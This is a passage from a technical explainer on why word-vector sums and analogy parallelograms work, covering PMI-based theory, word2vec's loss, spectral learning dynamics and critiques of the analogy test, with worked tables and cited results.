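The stricter definition also makes it unnecessary to choose a direction of KL divergence, because both divergences are small if every entry of the paraphrase error is small. The direction would otherwise matter for "koruna", which was also the name of Slovakia's currency until 2009. It would do worse on the divergence from the word to the set, which penalises the word's other uses.

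The next step is to compare the PMI of the set with the sum of its words' PMI values. By Bayes' rule, PMI(w,c) also equals log p(w|c)/p(w), so the sum is

$$\sum_i \mathrm{PMI}(w_i,c)=\log\frac{\prod_i p(w_i\mid c)}{\prod_i p(w_i)}$$

The PMI of the set taken together is log p(W|c)/p(W). Subtracting the sum from it leaves two terms:

$$\sigma_c-\tau,\qquad \sigma_c=\log\frac{p(W\mid c)}{\prod_i p(w_i\mid c)},\qquad \tau=\log\frac{p(W)}{\prod_i p(w_i)}$$

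Moving from the set to the single word w* adds the paraphrase error, which gives the lemma:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w_*,c)=\sum_i \mathrm{PMI}(w_i,c)+\rho_c+\sigma_c-\tau$$

Only ρ involves the paraphrasing word. The other two terms, τ and σ, make up the dependence error and depend only on how the words in the set relate to each other. The term τ is a single number that measures how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict. The term σ measures the same thing near a particular context word, so it has a separate value for each context word.

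The vectors of two strongly associated words can still add up correctly if the association is equally strong near every context word, because σ and τ then cancel. The sum becomes inaccurate when a context word changes the association. Near "mustard", "hot" and "dog" occur together far more often than their separate frequencies near "mustard" would suggest, so the sum of their vectors underestimates how strongly "hot dog" goes with "mustard". "Frankfurter" might be a good paraphrase of the set {"hot", "dog"}, since the two words mostly appear together when the topic is food, but its vector might still be far from their sum.

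The lemma is an identity, so it holds for any word and any set, including "bread" and {"man", "royal"}. For it to explain why sums work, the errors must be small for good paraphrases. This is hard to check from the word pairs that word2vec trains on, because both kinds of error depend on how often three or more words occur together.

### Two sums on the toy table

Since PMI is the logarithm of a ratio, adding PMI values multiplies the ratios. The table below gives the ratios for the toy words. Each ratio is how many times more common a context word is near the target than in the text overall. All four context words are equally common, so an unweighted average is enough.

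| | he | she | crown | bread | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| royal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| king | 1.60 | 0.40 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| man × royal | 1.60 | 0.40 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| man × king | 2.56 | 0.16 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 1.18 |
| man × woman | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

"Man" plus "royal" gives "king" exactly. "Man" affects only the pronouns and "royal" affects only "crown" and "bread", so neither interferes with the other.

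Adding the vectors for "man" and "king" multiplies their ratios, and the products average 1.18. No word can have such ratios, because if some neighbours are more common near a word, others must be less common, and the average has to stay at 1. Suppose the two words are independent near each context word, so that σ is zero. The average of the multiplied ratios then equals p(W) divided by the product of the separate probabilities, so τ is log 1.18, or 0.17. "Man" and "king" would therefore occur together 18% more often than chance predicts, only because both tend to occur near "he". Subtracting 0.17 from every entry of the sum gives a valid PMI vector, for a distribution in which "he" makes up 54% of the neighbours, compared with 40% for "king".

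That distribution counts maleness twice, which is probably wrong for real text. Addition works best when each word contributes something the others do not, and if a passage already contains "king", the word "man" may add almost no information about the neighbouring words. In the extreme case, the set {"man", "king"} has the same distribution as "king" alone, so "king" is a perfect paraphrase of the set. But the sum of the vectors still differs from the vector for "king" by the whole vector for "man", and all of that difference is dependence error.

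### The curved surface of PMI vectors

The rule that ratios must average 1 defines the curved surface on which all PMI vectors lie. Allen and colleagues construct this surface from the possible distributions over context words, which form a flat shape because their entries add up to 1. Dividing each entry by the context word's overall frequency stretches the shape but keeps it flat, and taking logarithms then bends it.

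With only two context words, each making up half of the text, the surface is a curve in the plane. A word that makes the first context word 1.6 times as common must make the second 0.4 times as common, which gives the point (0.47, −0.92). Doubling this vector would make the first context word 2.56 times as common, but a word that already makes up half of the text can at most double its share. The doubled vector is therefore not on the curve, which bends away from the straight line along the original vector.

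The surface passes through the origin, which represents a word that doesn't change how common other words are near it. Apart from the origin, the surface has no point whose entries are all positive or all negative, because a word cannot make all its neighbours more common or all of them less common.

The sum of two PMI vectors stays on the surface only if the two words' ratios are uncorrelated, meaning that the products of the ratios also average 1 when each context word is weighted by its frequency. The sum overshoots the surface when the words favour the same neighbours, as "man" and "king" do, and falls short when they favour opposite neighbours, as "man" and "woman" do, whose products average 0.82. Adding a word's vector to itself always overshoots, unless the vector is zero.

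Allen and colleagues use this to give each error a direction. The dependence error separates the sum from the surface, while the paraphrase error runs along the surface, from the point for the set to the point for the single word. Pairwise counts are therefore enough for a partial check of dependence. If a sum lies off the surface, the words must be dependent. A sum on the surface is weaker evidence of independence, because dependence could move the sum to a different point on the surface, although Allen and colleagues regard this as a meaningless coincidence.

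### Why a close sum does not prove a paraphrase

If a word is a good paraphrase of a set of words, and those words are independent enough, its vector must be close to the sum of theirs. The reverse doesn't follow, because a large paraphrase error and a large dependence error could cancel. Even the exact match between "man" plus "royal" and "king" could arise this way, since the toy table doesn't specify how "man" and "royal" behave when they occur together. With tens of thousands of context words, though, the errors would have to cancel in every entry of the vector, which Allen and Hospedales consider highly unlikely.

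Compression is a more realistic source of false matches, because training reduces PMI vectors to a few hundred numbers, which can bring two quite different vectors close together. The vector nearest to a sum may also not be very close to it. In Mikolov and colleagues' example, the nearest word to "Russian" plus "river" was "Moscow", which cannot replace those two words.

Word2vec's shift of log *k* adds another error. A sum of *m* vectors contains the shift *m* times, but the paraphrasing word's vector contains it only once, so every entry of the sum is too low by (*m* − 1) log *k*. With two words and *k* = 5, this error is 1.61, almost ten times the 0.17 from the dependence between "man" and "king".

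Cosine similarity hides much, but not all, of this error. Without the shift, the sum of "man" and "royal" has a cosine of 1.00 with "king" and 0.86 with "royal". If we subtract 1.61 from every entry of the toy vectors before adding them, the cosines become 0.98 and 0.97. "King" still ranks first, but a little noise could reverse the order.

### Tests on phrases

Researchers were adding vectors to represent phrases well before word2vec. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mitchell and Lapata explored both additive and multiplicative ways of combining word vectors in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition* (2008). The two approaches are related, since multiplying vectors entry by entry is the same as adding PMI vectors if the entries are ratios of probabilities.

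The most direct test of the theory uses PMI vectors for whole phrases. In one such test, described by Allen, *When the Whole Is Less Than the Sum of Its Parts* (Paperno and Baroni, 2016) compares an adjective-noun phrase's PMI vector with the sum of the vectors for its two words. The difference depends on how much a context word changes the tendency of the adjective and noun to form a phrase, much like σ − τ in the lemma. The sum was too high in 92% of the cases tested. This fits the idea that the two words often carry overlapping information, though overlap needn't be the only cause. Giving the entries different weights made the predictions more accurate.

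Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, tested whether a word's word2vec vector is the sum of vectors for its parts, such as "weight" + "y" + "ly" for "weightily". They took 278 words with several suffixes and left out one word at a time. From the remaining words, they computed the best-fitting vector for each root and suffix, then added the relevant ones to predict the missing word's vector. The predictions had an average cosine of 0.44 with the true vectors, higher than in any trial in which they shuffled the words' parts at random, so the additive pattern is real. But a cosine of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of a vector's squared length. The test also favored addition, because they chose the parts' vectors to make the sums work as well as possible.

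Nagar and colleagues ran a larger test on modern embedding models, which produce one vector for any piece of text. They took 8,956 English compounds, such as "bookstore" and "toothache", and tried to predict each compound's vector from the vectors of its two parts. They compared simple addition with five other methods, including ridge regression, which learns the best linear combination of all the numbers in both vectors.

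| Model | Cosine, addition | Cosine, ridge regression | Separation from chance, addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.922 | 0.824 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.829 |
| OpenAI | 0.609 | 0.767 | 0.819 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.932 | 0.289 |

The last column, which matters most, measures how far the predictions' cosines lie from those of 1,000 random pairs of compounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. BERT, an older model, has the highest cosine for addition, but its vectors for unrelated compounds are also very similar to each other. For the three newer models, addition came close to the best method. Multiplying the vectors entry by entry failed, with cosines near zero, presumably because these vectors contain positive and negative numbers that are not ratios of probabilities.

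The comparison with random pairs is an easy test. The sum of "book" and "store" only has to resemble "bookstore" more than "bookstore" resembles "seashell", and a model would probably pass even if it captured only part of the meaning. A harder test used phrases such as "red ball". In the Google and Mistral models, only "red-colored ball" was closer to "red ball" than the sum of "red" and "ball" was, and "ball is red-colored" was farther away. In the OpenAI model, the sum was not clearly closer than the reworded sentences.

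Addition also worked for 10,000 invented compounds, such as "zoodough". Nagar and colleagues conclude that the additive pattern comes from the models' architecture and not from their training, which seems too strong. If "zoodough" never appeared in training, a model has little to build its vector from except "zoo" and "dough", so one would expect a vector close to their sum. Separating the effects of architecture and training would require comparing these models with untrained ones or with the same architecture trained differently.

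### Idioms, negation and word order

Adding word vectors can fail when an expression's meaning doesn't follow from its parts. A "ladybird" is a beetle, and the "Red Cross" is an organisation. Other examples, from Guo and colleagues, are phrasal verbs such as "give up" and sarcastic remarks such as "Great job, you broke it again". The usual remedy for fixed expressions is to treat the whole phrase as one word with its own vector, as Mikolov and colleagues did with common phrases. This doesn't help with sarcasm, which depends on the situation and can use any words.

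Even some transparent phrases do not state how their words are related, and addition cannot supply that relation. A red ball is red in colour, while a chocolate ball is made of chocolate. Addition combines the two words' vectors in the same way in both cases, so any difference in the relation has to come from the vectors themselves.

Negation is a deeper problem for addition, because no single vector can reverse the meaning of every word it is added to. If adding the vector for "not" turned "good" into something like "bad", it should also turn "bad" into something like "good". Adding it twice would then lead back to the original word, which is possible only if the vector for "not" is zero, and in that case "good" and "bad" would need the same vector.

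A sum of word vectors doesn't depend on word order, so "milk chocolate" and "chocolate milk" get identical vectors. The paraphrase lemma still holds, because it concerns the set {"milk", "chocolate"}, but the set's induced distribution mixes the contexts of both phrases and so doesn't distinguish the sweet from the drink.

One alternative to addition treats the two words differently. In *Nouns are Vectors, Adjectives are Matrices* (2010), Baroni and Zamparelli represent an adjective as a table of numbers that transforms the noun's vector. The table can stretch, rotate or reverse different parts of the vector, so this method can distinguish the modifier from the word it modifies. It also needs far more data, because each adjective requires a table of 90,000 numbers if the vectors have 300.

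## What survives when word statistics are compressed

The results about differences and sums of PMI vectors explain trained vectors only if they still hold after each PMI vector is compressed from more than 100,000 numbers to a few hundred.

Semantic relations survive if the compression is a linear projection, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones, with the same weights for every word. For example, the four entries in the toy table could become two: the entry for "he" minus the entry for "she", and the entry for "crown" minus the entry for "bread".

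| Target word | he − she | crown − bread |
|---|---|---|
| man | 1.39 | 0 |
| woman | −1.39 | 0 |
| royal | 0 | 2.20 |
| king | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| queen | −1.39 | 2.20 |

After projection, "man" plus "royal" still gives "king", and the offset from "man" to "king" equals the offset from "woman" to "queen". This works for any choice of weights, because projecting the sum of two vectors gives the same result as adding their projections. If a sum was slightly wrong before projection, its new error is the projection of the old one.

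However, the two new numbers don't reflect anything that raises "he" and "she" equally. Suppose a word has the context-word distribution 0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15. Its PMI vector is (0.34, 0.34, −0.51, −0.51), but both of its new numbers are zero, as they would be for a word with no effect on its surroundings. Any two words whose PMI vectors differ only in the discarded directions get identical short vectors. So four short vectors can form a parallelogram even when their PMI vectors don't. A parallelogram of PMI vectors always survives, though it may become flatter. Allen and colleagues also point out that PMI vectors are unevenly spread, because word frequencies are so uneven, and that projection may make crowded regions more crowded. Even a small error there can make the wrong word the nearest.

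Compression can also help. Many PMI entries are based on only a few co-occurrences, so some of the discarded directions contain mostly noise. This may partly explain why word2vec's short vectors beat Levy and Goldberg's long ones on grammatical analogies.

### Least squares and word2vec

The simplest way to find a good linear projection is to choose the vectors that minimise the squared errors:

$$\sum_{w,c}\bigl(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}-\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)\bigr)^2$$

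If the context vectors are fixed, finding the best vector for one target word is ordinary linear regression. The context vectors are the inputs, the word's PMI values are the outcomes, and the target vector is the list of coefficients. Writing **C** for the table with the context vectors as its columns and **p** for the word's PMI vector, the solution is

$$\mathbf{w}=(\mathbf{C}\mathbf{C}^{\top})^{-1}\mathbf{C}\,\mathbf{p}$$

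Everything in front of **p** is the same for every word, so this is a linear projection. When both sets of vectors are free to vary, the best solution with *d* numbers per word keeps the *d* eigenvectors of the PMI table whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. The error in each dot product is then exactly the contribution of the discarded eigenvectors.

Word2vec projects PMI vectors too, but not linearly. As Allen and colleagues show, its training settles when the following errors, each multiplied by its context vector, add up to zero for every target word:

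$$\bigl(p(w,c)+k\,p(w)\,p(c)\bigr)\bigl(\sigma(\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k)-\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c})\bigr)$$

In least squares, the error is PMI(w,c) − **w**·**c**. Word2vec passes both quantities through the sigmoid σ, which flattens extreme values. For example, σ(4) is 0.982 and σ(5) is 0.993, so the difference between 4 and 5 hardly matters. Word2vec also weights each error by how often the pair occurs, so each target word has its own weights and, in effect, its own projection.

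The weights may do less damage than this suggests. The first bracket equals p(w)p(c) times the sum of *k* and the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence. When *k* is 5 or more, that ratio is well below *k* for most pairs, so the weight is roughly proportional to p(w)p(c). Since p(w) is the same in all of a target word's errors, it cancels, leaving nearly the same context weights for every target word.

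### Why a word's two vectors differ

Giving each word a single vector fails because PMI tables have negative eigenvalues. Suppose, for example, that "Hong" and "Kong" are the only words, and that each has a PMI of 1 with the other and 0 with itself. If each word had a single vector for both roles, and dot products had to equal PMIs, each vector's dot product with itself would be 0, so both vectors would have zero length. The two words' dot product with each other would then also be 0, not 1.

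This table has the eigenvector (1, 1) with eigenvalue 1, and the eigenvector (1, −1) with eigenvalue −1. The problem disappears if a word's context vector is a copy of its target vector in which the numbers that belong to negative eigenvalues have the opposite sign:

| Word | Target vector | Context vector |
|---|---|---|
| Hong | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Kong | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |

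The target vector for "Hong" now has a dot product of 1 with the context vector for "Kong" and 0 with its own context vector, as the table requires.

Comparing two target vectors gives different results. "Hong" and "Kong" have a dot product of 0, and each has a dot product of 1 with itself. In general, Allen and colleagues find that the dot product of two target vectors differs from the approximate PMI by twice the part that comes from negative eigenvalues. Averaging each word's target and context vectors halves this error, which partly justifies adding them, as GloVe does.

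But whether it counts as an error depends on what one wants to measure. "Hong" and "Kong" are related but not similar, since each has the other as its neighbour. Their PMI vectors, (0, 1) and (1, 0), are at right angles, and so are their target vectors. More generally, the table of dot products between target vectors has the same eigenvectors as the table for full PMI vectors, except for those that compression discards. The eigenvalues differ: where the PMI table has an eigenvalue λ, the table for target vectors has |λ| and the table for full PMI vectors has λ². Comparing target vectors is therefore like comparing full PMI vectors, except that the strongest patterns dominate less. This fits the earlier finding that target vectors identify similar words better than related ones.

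Negative eigenvalues are common. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that they made up about half of the total in tables from Wikipedia. The same paper gives a reason to expect solutions with flipped signs, even though the loss also permits solutions that stretch one set of vectors and shrink the other. If training takes very small steps, the difference **WᵀW** − **CᵀC** between the two sets (with one word per row) never changes, so sets that start balanced stay balanced. This supports the idea that word2vec's cosines are meaningful because of how training starts, not because of the loss.

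### A test on 17 million words

Allen and colleagues compared the loss functions on text8, a sample of about 17 million words from Wikipedia, using vectors of 500 numbers. They also tested a least-squares model that gives each word a single vector for both roles. The first two score columns show correlations with human ratings from the relatedness and similarity subsets of WordSim-353, and the last shows the share of correct answers on Google's set of about 20,000 analogy questions.

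| Loss | Relatedness | Similarity | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.628 | 0.703 | 0.283 |
| Least squares, one vector per word | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.411 |
| Least squares, two vectors per word | 0.727 | 0.791 | 0.425 |

Least squares scored much higher on every test, as expected if linear projection preserves meaning better. But the least-squares loss also has no frequency weights and fits PMI without the log *k* shift that distorts cosines, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from linearity. Giving each word a single vector lowered the scores very little, so negative eigenvalues contribute little to them.

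### A table that matches word2vec better

A later experiment seems to contradict this one. Karkada, Simon and colleagues also made vectors from a least-squares fit to PMI, using 2 billion words of Wikipedia (*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, 2025). These vectors solved only 8.4% of the analogies, while word2vec solved 68.0%.

The likely explanation is how the experiments treated pairs that rarely or never co-occur. These pairs have extremely negative PMI, and a least-squares fit uses much of its limited capacity on them because it penalises large errors most. Allen and colleagues entered −1 for every pair that never co-occurred, which kept those pairs from dominating the fit. The two experiments also used very different amounts of text, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

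Karkada and colleagues avoid the problem by approximating word2vec's loss before looking for its minimum. Word2vec's dot products start near zero, where σ(x) is close to the straight line ½ + x/4. With *k* = 1, putting this line in place of σ(**w**·**c**) turns word2vec's error, σ(PMI) − σ(**w**·**c**), into a quarter of M* − **w**·**c**, where

$$M^\star(w,c)=\frac{p(w,c)-p(w)\,p(c)}{\tfrac12\bigl(p(w,c)+p(w)\,p(c)\bigr)}$$

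The numerator is actual co-occurrence minus the co-occurrence expected by chance, and the denominator is the average of the two. M* also equals 4σ(PMI) − 2, so it is PMI flattened by the same sigmoid that word2vec uses.

| Actual co-occurrence divided by chance | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | −2 |
| 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.33 |
| 0.4 | −0.92 | −0.86 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 1.96 |

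The two measures nearly agree for moderate associations, but M* always stays between −2 and 2. A pair that never co-occurs therefore needs no special treatment, and a rare pair that co-occurs once by chance can't produce a very large entry.

The approximate loss is quadratic in the dot products. Apart from a constant, it is

$$\tfrac14\sum_{w,c}\bigl(p(w,c)+p(w)\,p(c)\bigr)\bigl(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}-M^\star(w,c)\bigr)^2$$

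*The Spectral Underpinning of word2vec* had already used a second-order approximation of this kind in 2020, for the version of skip-gram without negative sampling. It derived its result for one-dimensional vectors and checked it for longer vectors by experiment.

Minimising a sum with arbitrary weights is a hard computational problem with no general formula. Karkada and colleagues therefore reweight the pairs so that all of them count equally, which resembles what word2vec does when it skips many occurrences of common words. They also give each word one vector for both roles. The minimum is then unique apart from rotations, and simple to write down. If Φ holds the eigenvectors of M* and λ its eigenvalues, from the largest down, number *j* in the vector for word *i* is

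$$W_{ij}=\Phi_{ij}\sqrt{\lambda_j}$$

The square root appears because a dot product multiplies two such numbers, which restores the full eigenvalue.

### How closely this matches word2vec

The comparison used the 10,000 most common words and vectors of 200 numbers. MEN, like WordSim-353, is a set of human ratings of word pairs.

| Method | Analogies | MEN | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
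| Training on the approximate loss | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Eigenvectors of M* | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| PMI with negative values set to zero | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

Vectors computed directly from M* come close to word2vec on all three tests. Setting negative PMI values to zero works about as well for matching human ratings, so M* has an advantage only on analogies.

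Karkada and colleagues also compared the directions along which the vectors vary most, because high scores alone wouldn't prove that the two methods learn the same thing. In both word2vec and the approximation, the words closest to the first direction were names such as "Jones" and "Scott". The second direction was associated with government and the third with geography, all common topics on Wikipedia. The 11th direction in word2vec and the 10th in the approximation were both close to words such as "combat" and "enemy". By the 100th, the nearest words no longer matched or suggested a clear topic. The two methods therefore match well on the strong patterns, a handful of which also account for much of the offset in many analogies.

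### One pattern after another

The approximation also predicts the order in which training learns the eigenvectors. At the start, when all the vectors are tiny and random, each pattern grows in proportion to its current strength, at a rate set by its eigenvalue. It then levels off once its squared strength reaches the eigenvalue. If the squared strength starts at s₀², the time this takes is roughly

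$$\tau=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{\lambda}{s_0^2}$$

Suppose s₀² is 0.0001. A pattern with an eigenvalue of 10 reaches half its final squared strength in 1.15 units of time, one with an eigenvalue of 5 in 2.16, and one with an eigenvalue of 1 in 9.21. When the first pattern is half-grown, the second has less than 1% of its final squared strength. Training therefore adds patterns almost one at a time, strongest first, until the vectors have no dimensions left for more. Stopping early has much the same effect as using vectors with fewer dimensions, since both leave out the weaker patterns.

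Karkada and colleagues prove this for vectors that start aligned with the eigenvectors. For a random start, their derivation drops terms that become negligible as the starting values shrink, and they leave a fully rigorous proof to future work. In experiments, the predicted growth curves matched the approximate model well, even with ordinary starting values.

Real word2vec follows the same course, but with some mixing between patterns. To find out why, Karkada and colleagues changed one part of word2vec at a time, using a smaller text. Approximating the loss hardly changed the growth curves, but weighting all pairs equally separated the patterns cleanly. Word2vec's frequency weights therefore seem to cause the mixing. The theory also leaves out separate context vectors, and they didn't test it against GloVe.

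### Next-token prediction

Large language models learn from longer stretches of text, predicting each token (a word or a piece of one) from everything before it. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) finds a comparable order of learning in models trained this way.

Their table has a row for each token and a column for each context, where a context is the whole preceding sequence. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows that context in the training text and 0 otherwise, and the column's average is then subtracted from each entry. The table ignores how often a token follows a context because the theory describes training that continues indefinitely. As training goes on, the scores of tokens that never follow a context keep falling relative to the scores of those that do, and this gap eventually outweighs every difference in frequency.

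A table with different rows and columns splits into patterns that take the place of eigenvectors. Each pattern has one list of numbers for the tokens and another for the contexts, and its strength is called its singular value. As with M*, the trained vectors contain each pattern scaled by the square root of its strength, apart from their overall length. In a small set of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…", the strongest pattern separated animals from plants, and the second separated mammals from other animals.

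Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that when a model minimises squared error, each pattern appears abruptly, after a time inversely proportional to its singular value. They observed patterns appearing in the same order with the loss that language models use, but have no proof for that case. A small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, could tell animals from plants after 20 passes through the data. It learned finer distinctions, such as which organisms live in water, between passes 40 and 200.

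The theory assumes that vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, so nothing has to be discarded, but vectors in practical models have far fewer dimensions. It also treats each context's vector as freely adjustable, although a real network has to compute it from the context's tokens. In tests on children's stories and Wikipedia text, single patterns often had no recognisable meaning. Categories such as past-tense verbs and proper names appeared only when Zhao and Thrampoulidis grouped words by the combination of their signs on the five to seven strongest patterns.

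## Analogy as a parallelogram, and how it is tested

The idea that an analogy forms a parallelogram is forty years older than word2vec. In 1973 the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that concepts are points in a mental space, and that the relation between two concepts is the difference between their points. To solve "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", a person would take the step from "rat" to "pig" and repeat it from "goat". *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) reports that the model worked well for a small set of animal names but led to little for decades. Rumelhart and Abrahamson had placed the animals by multidimensional scaling, which turns judgements of similarity into positions on a map, and nobody could collect such judgements for a whole vocabulary.

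Word vectors give each common word in a text a position. Mikolov and colleagues got from "king" to "queen" by subtracting the vector for "man" and adding the vector for "woman". This kind of parallelogram then became a standard test of word vectors.

### The vector-offset test

Each question has the form "a is to a* as b is to what?", and the expected answer is called b*. The test adds the offset from a to a* to the vector for b, then picks the word x whose vector has the highest cosine with the result:

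$$\underset{x\,\notin\,\{a,\,a^*,\,b\}}{\arg\max}\;\cos(\mathbf{x},\;\mathbf{a}^*-\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b})$$

The candidates are all the words in the vocabulary except the three in the question, so a random guess is almost never right. An answer must match the expected word exactly, and a synonym counts as a mistake.

In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) introduced the best-known set of analogy questions. They listed word pairs by hand for each of 14 relations, then combined the pairs into questions. A list of 68 American cities and their states, for example, gave about 2,500 questions. The whole set has 19,544 questions, 8,869 about meaning and 10,675 about grammar. Their best skip-gram vectors, trained on 6 billion words of news, gave the right answer to about 66% of them. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead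 of using one, raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. This suggests that a single offset contains much that is specific to its pair.

The set is unbalanced. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) reports that 38% of the questions match cities with their countries or states, while fewer than 3% are about gender. The Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS; Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) is balanced, with 50 word pairs for each of its 40 relations, enough for 98,000 questions in total. The relations fall into four types: inflection, such as plurals; derivation, such as adding "un-" to an adjective; encyclopedic facts, such as capitals and animal sounds; and dictionary relations, such as synonyms and opposites.

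### Which relations succeed

Accuracy varies widely between relations, and both factual and grammatical relations can be easy or hard. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, trained word2vec on Wikipedia and scored it with a variant of the test. It correctly answered 91% of the questions about well-known capitals and 76% of those about family words such as "brother" and "sister", but only 24% of those about turning adjectives into adverbs and 15% of those about currencies.

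BATS is harder. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) tested word2vec vectors that Google had trained on news. Their accuracy was 69% on inflection, 20% on encyclopedic facts, 16% on derivation and 6% on dictionary relations. The last result is unsurprising, because "car" and "auto" are synonyms in either order and swapping them reverses the offset, so there is no reason to expect the offsets of synonyms to share a direction. Many words also have several synonyms or opposites, but the test usually accepts only one.

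### A sum of three similarities

If every vector has length 1, as is usual in this test, the formula can be rewritten without any offset. The cosine of a candidate x with **a*** − **a** + **b** is then proportional to

$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{a}^*)-\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{a})+\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{b})$$

The test therefore looks for a word that is similar to a* and b but not to a. "Queen" is a good answer because it resembles "king" and "woman" more than it resembles "man".

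Levy and Goldberg noticed that one large similarity can outweigh the other two. For the question "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", their vectors gave "Mosul", another Iraqi city, instead of "Iraq". The table shows the cosines for vectors made directly from counts.

| Candidate | With "England" | With "London" | With "Baghdad" | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
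| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

"Iraq" is much more like "England" than "Mosul" is, since Iraq and England are both countries, but the difference is tiny compared with the similarities to "Baghdad". The last column multiplies the cosines with "England" and "Baghdad" and divides by the cosine with "London" (plus 0.001, to avoid dividing by zero). Multiplication makes proportional differences count, so the small cosines matter as much as the large one, and "Iraq" scores higher than "Mosul".

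The same experiment tested whether analogies depend on compression. The count vectors listed PMI values, with negative values set to zero, and had a separate entry for each context word in each of four positions around the target. Each word therefore had roughly 750,000 entries, compared with 600 for word2vec. Both kinds of vector came from the same 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. The table shows accuracy on Google's questions.

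| Scoring method | Word2vec | Count vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of similarities | 62.7% | 45.1% |
| Product of similarities | 66.7% | 68.2% |
| Direction of the offset only | 14.5% | 0.8% |

With the product, count vectors did slightly better than word2vec, so the co-occurrence counts already contain the information needed to solve analogies. An explanation of analogies can therefore start from word statistics. But the result is weaker evidence that the count vectors form parallelograms, because only the sum corresponds to adding an offset, and with the sum they did much worse than word2vec.

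The last row comes from a stricter method, which picks the word x whose offset from b is closest in direction to the offset from a to a*. It ignores how far x is from b. For "man is to woman as king is to what?", it tends to find words that are feminine but not royal. The method was more useful for ranking given word pairs by how well they fitted a relation. On that task it scored 44.8%, compared with 38.5% for the sum.

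### Leaving out the given words

The test fails unless words from the question are excluded as answers. When Linzen let three word2vec models choose any word, the nearest word was b in 93% of cases, as in "debug is to debugging as scream is to scream", and a* in another 5%.

Fournier and colleagues worked out why. For vectors of length 1, b* is closer than b to the computed point only if

$$(\mathbf{a}^*-\mathbf{a})\cdot(\mathbf{b}^*-\mathbf{b})>1-\cos(\mathbf{b},\mathbf{b}^*)$$

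The right-hand side is half the squared length of the offset from b to b*. If the two offsets are equally long, the condition holds when the cosine between them exceeds 0.5, meaning the angle is less than 60 degrees. The angle between offsets in real word vectors is rarely that small.

Once the test removes b from the candidate answers, the next nearest word may be the right answer just because it is similar to b. Linzen measured this with two simpler methods. One returns the nearest neighbour of b, and the other leaves out a and returns the word nearest to the sum of a* and b.

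| Words on each side in training | Full test | Nearest to a* + b | Nearest to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 | 58% | 32% | 25% |

The offset clearly helps, since the full test did much better than either shortcut. But the model with the lowest score benefited most from the offset, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to which vectors have the most regular offsets. For plurals, the extreme case, the nearest neighbour of b was the right answer 70% of the time with the five-word window, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave the right answer 45% of the time.

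Reversing the questions should make no difference if the offsets are parallel, because reversal only changes each offset's sign. But accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. For American cities it fell from 69% to 17%, partly because a state has many cities but only one counts as correct. Multiple possible answers can't explain the drop from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals. A more likely reason is that the nearest neighbours of a country are other countries. Across the relations, the change in accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with the change in how often the nearest neighbour of b was correct.

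Other work points the same way. Rogers, Drozd and Li found in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (2017) that accuracy was higher for relations whose two words are more similar. Fournier and colleagues then split the score of the correct answer into separate parts. Writing **o** for the offset from a to a*, and **o**′ for the offset from b to b*, the dot product is

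$$(\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{o})\cdot\mathbf{b}^*=\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{b}^*+\mathbf{o}\cdot\mathbf{o}'+\mathbf{o}\cdot\mathbf{b}$$

The part that measures the similarity of b and b* was large for the BATS relations. The part that measures whether the offsets agree was positive for every relation, but almost always smaller than the first.

Similarity is somewhat relevant, because if "Paris" and "France" differed only in that one is the capital of the other, they should be similar in every other respect. But two words can be similar without standing in the relation, and the test cannot distinguish these cases.

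### Measuring direction alone

Because the test is flawed, its results don't settle whether word pairs that share a relation really form parallelograms. Fournier and colleagues checked this by measuring the cosines between the offsets of word pairs in each BATS relation, instead of searching for a nearest word.

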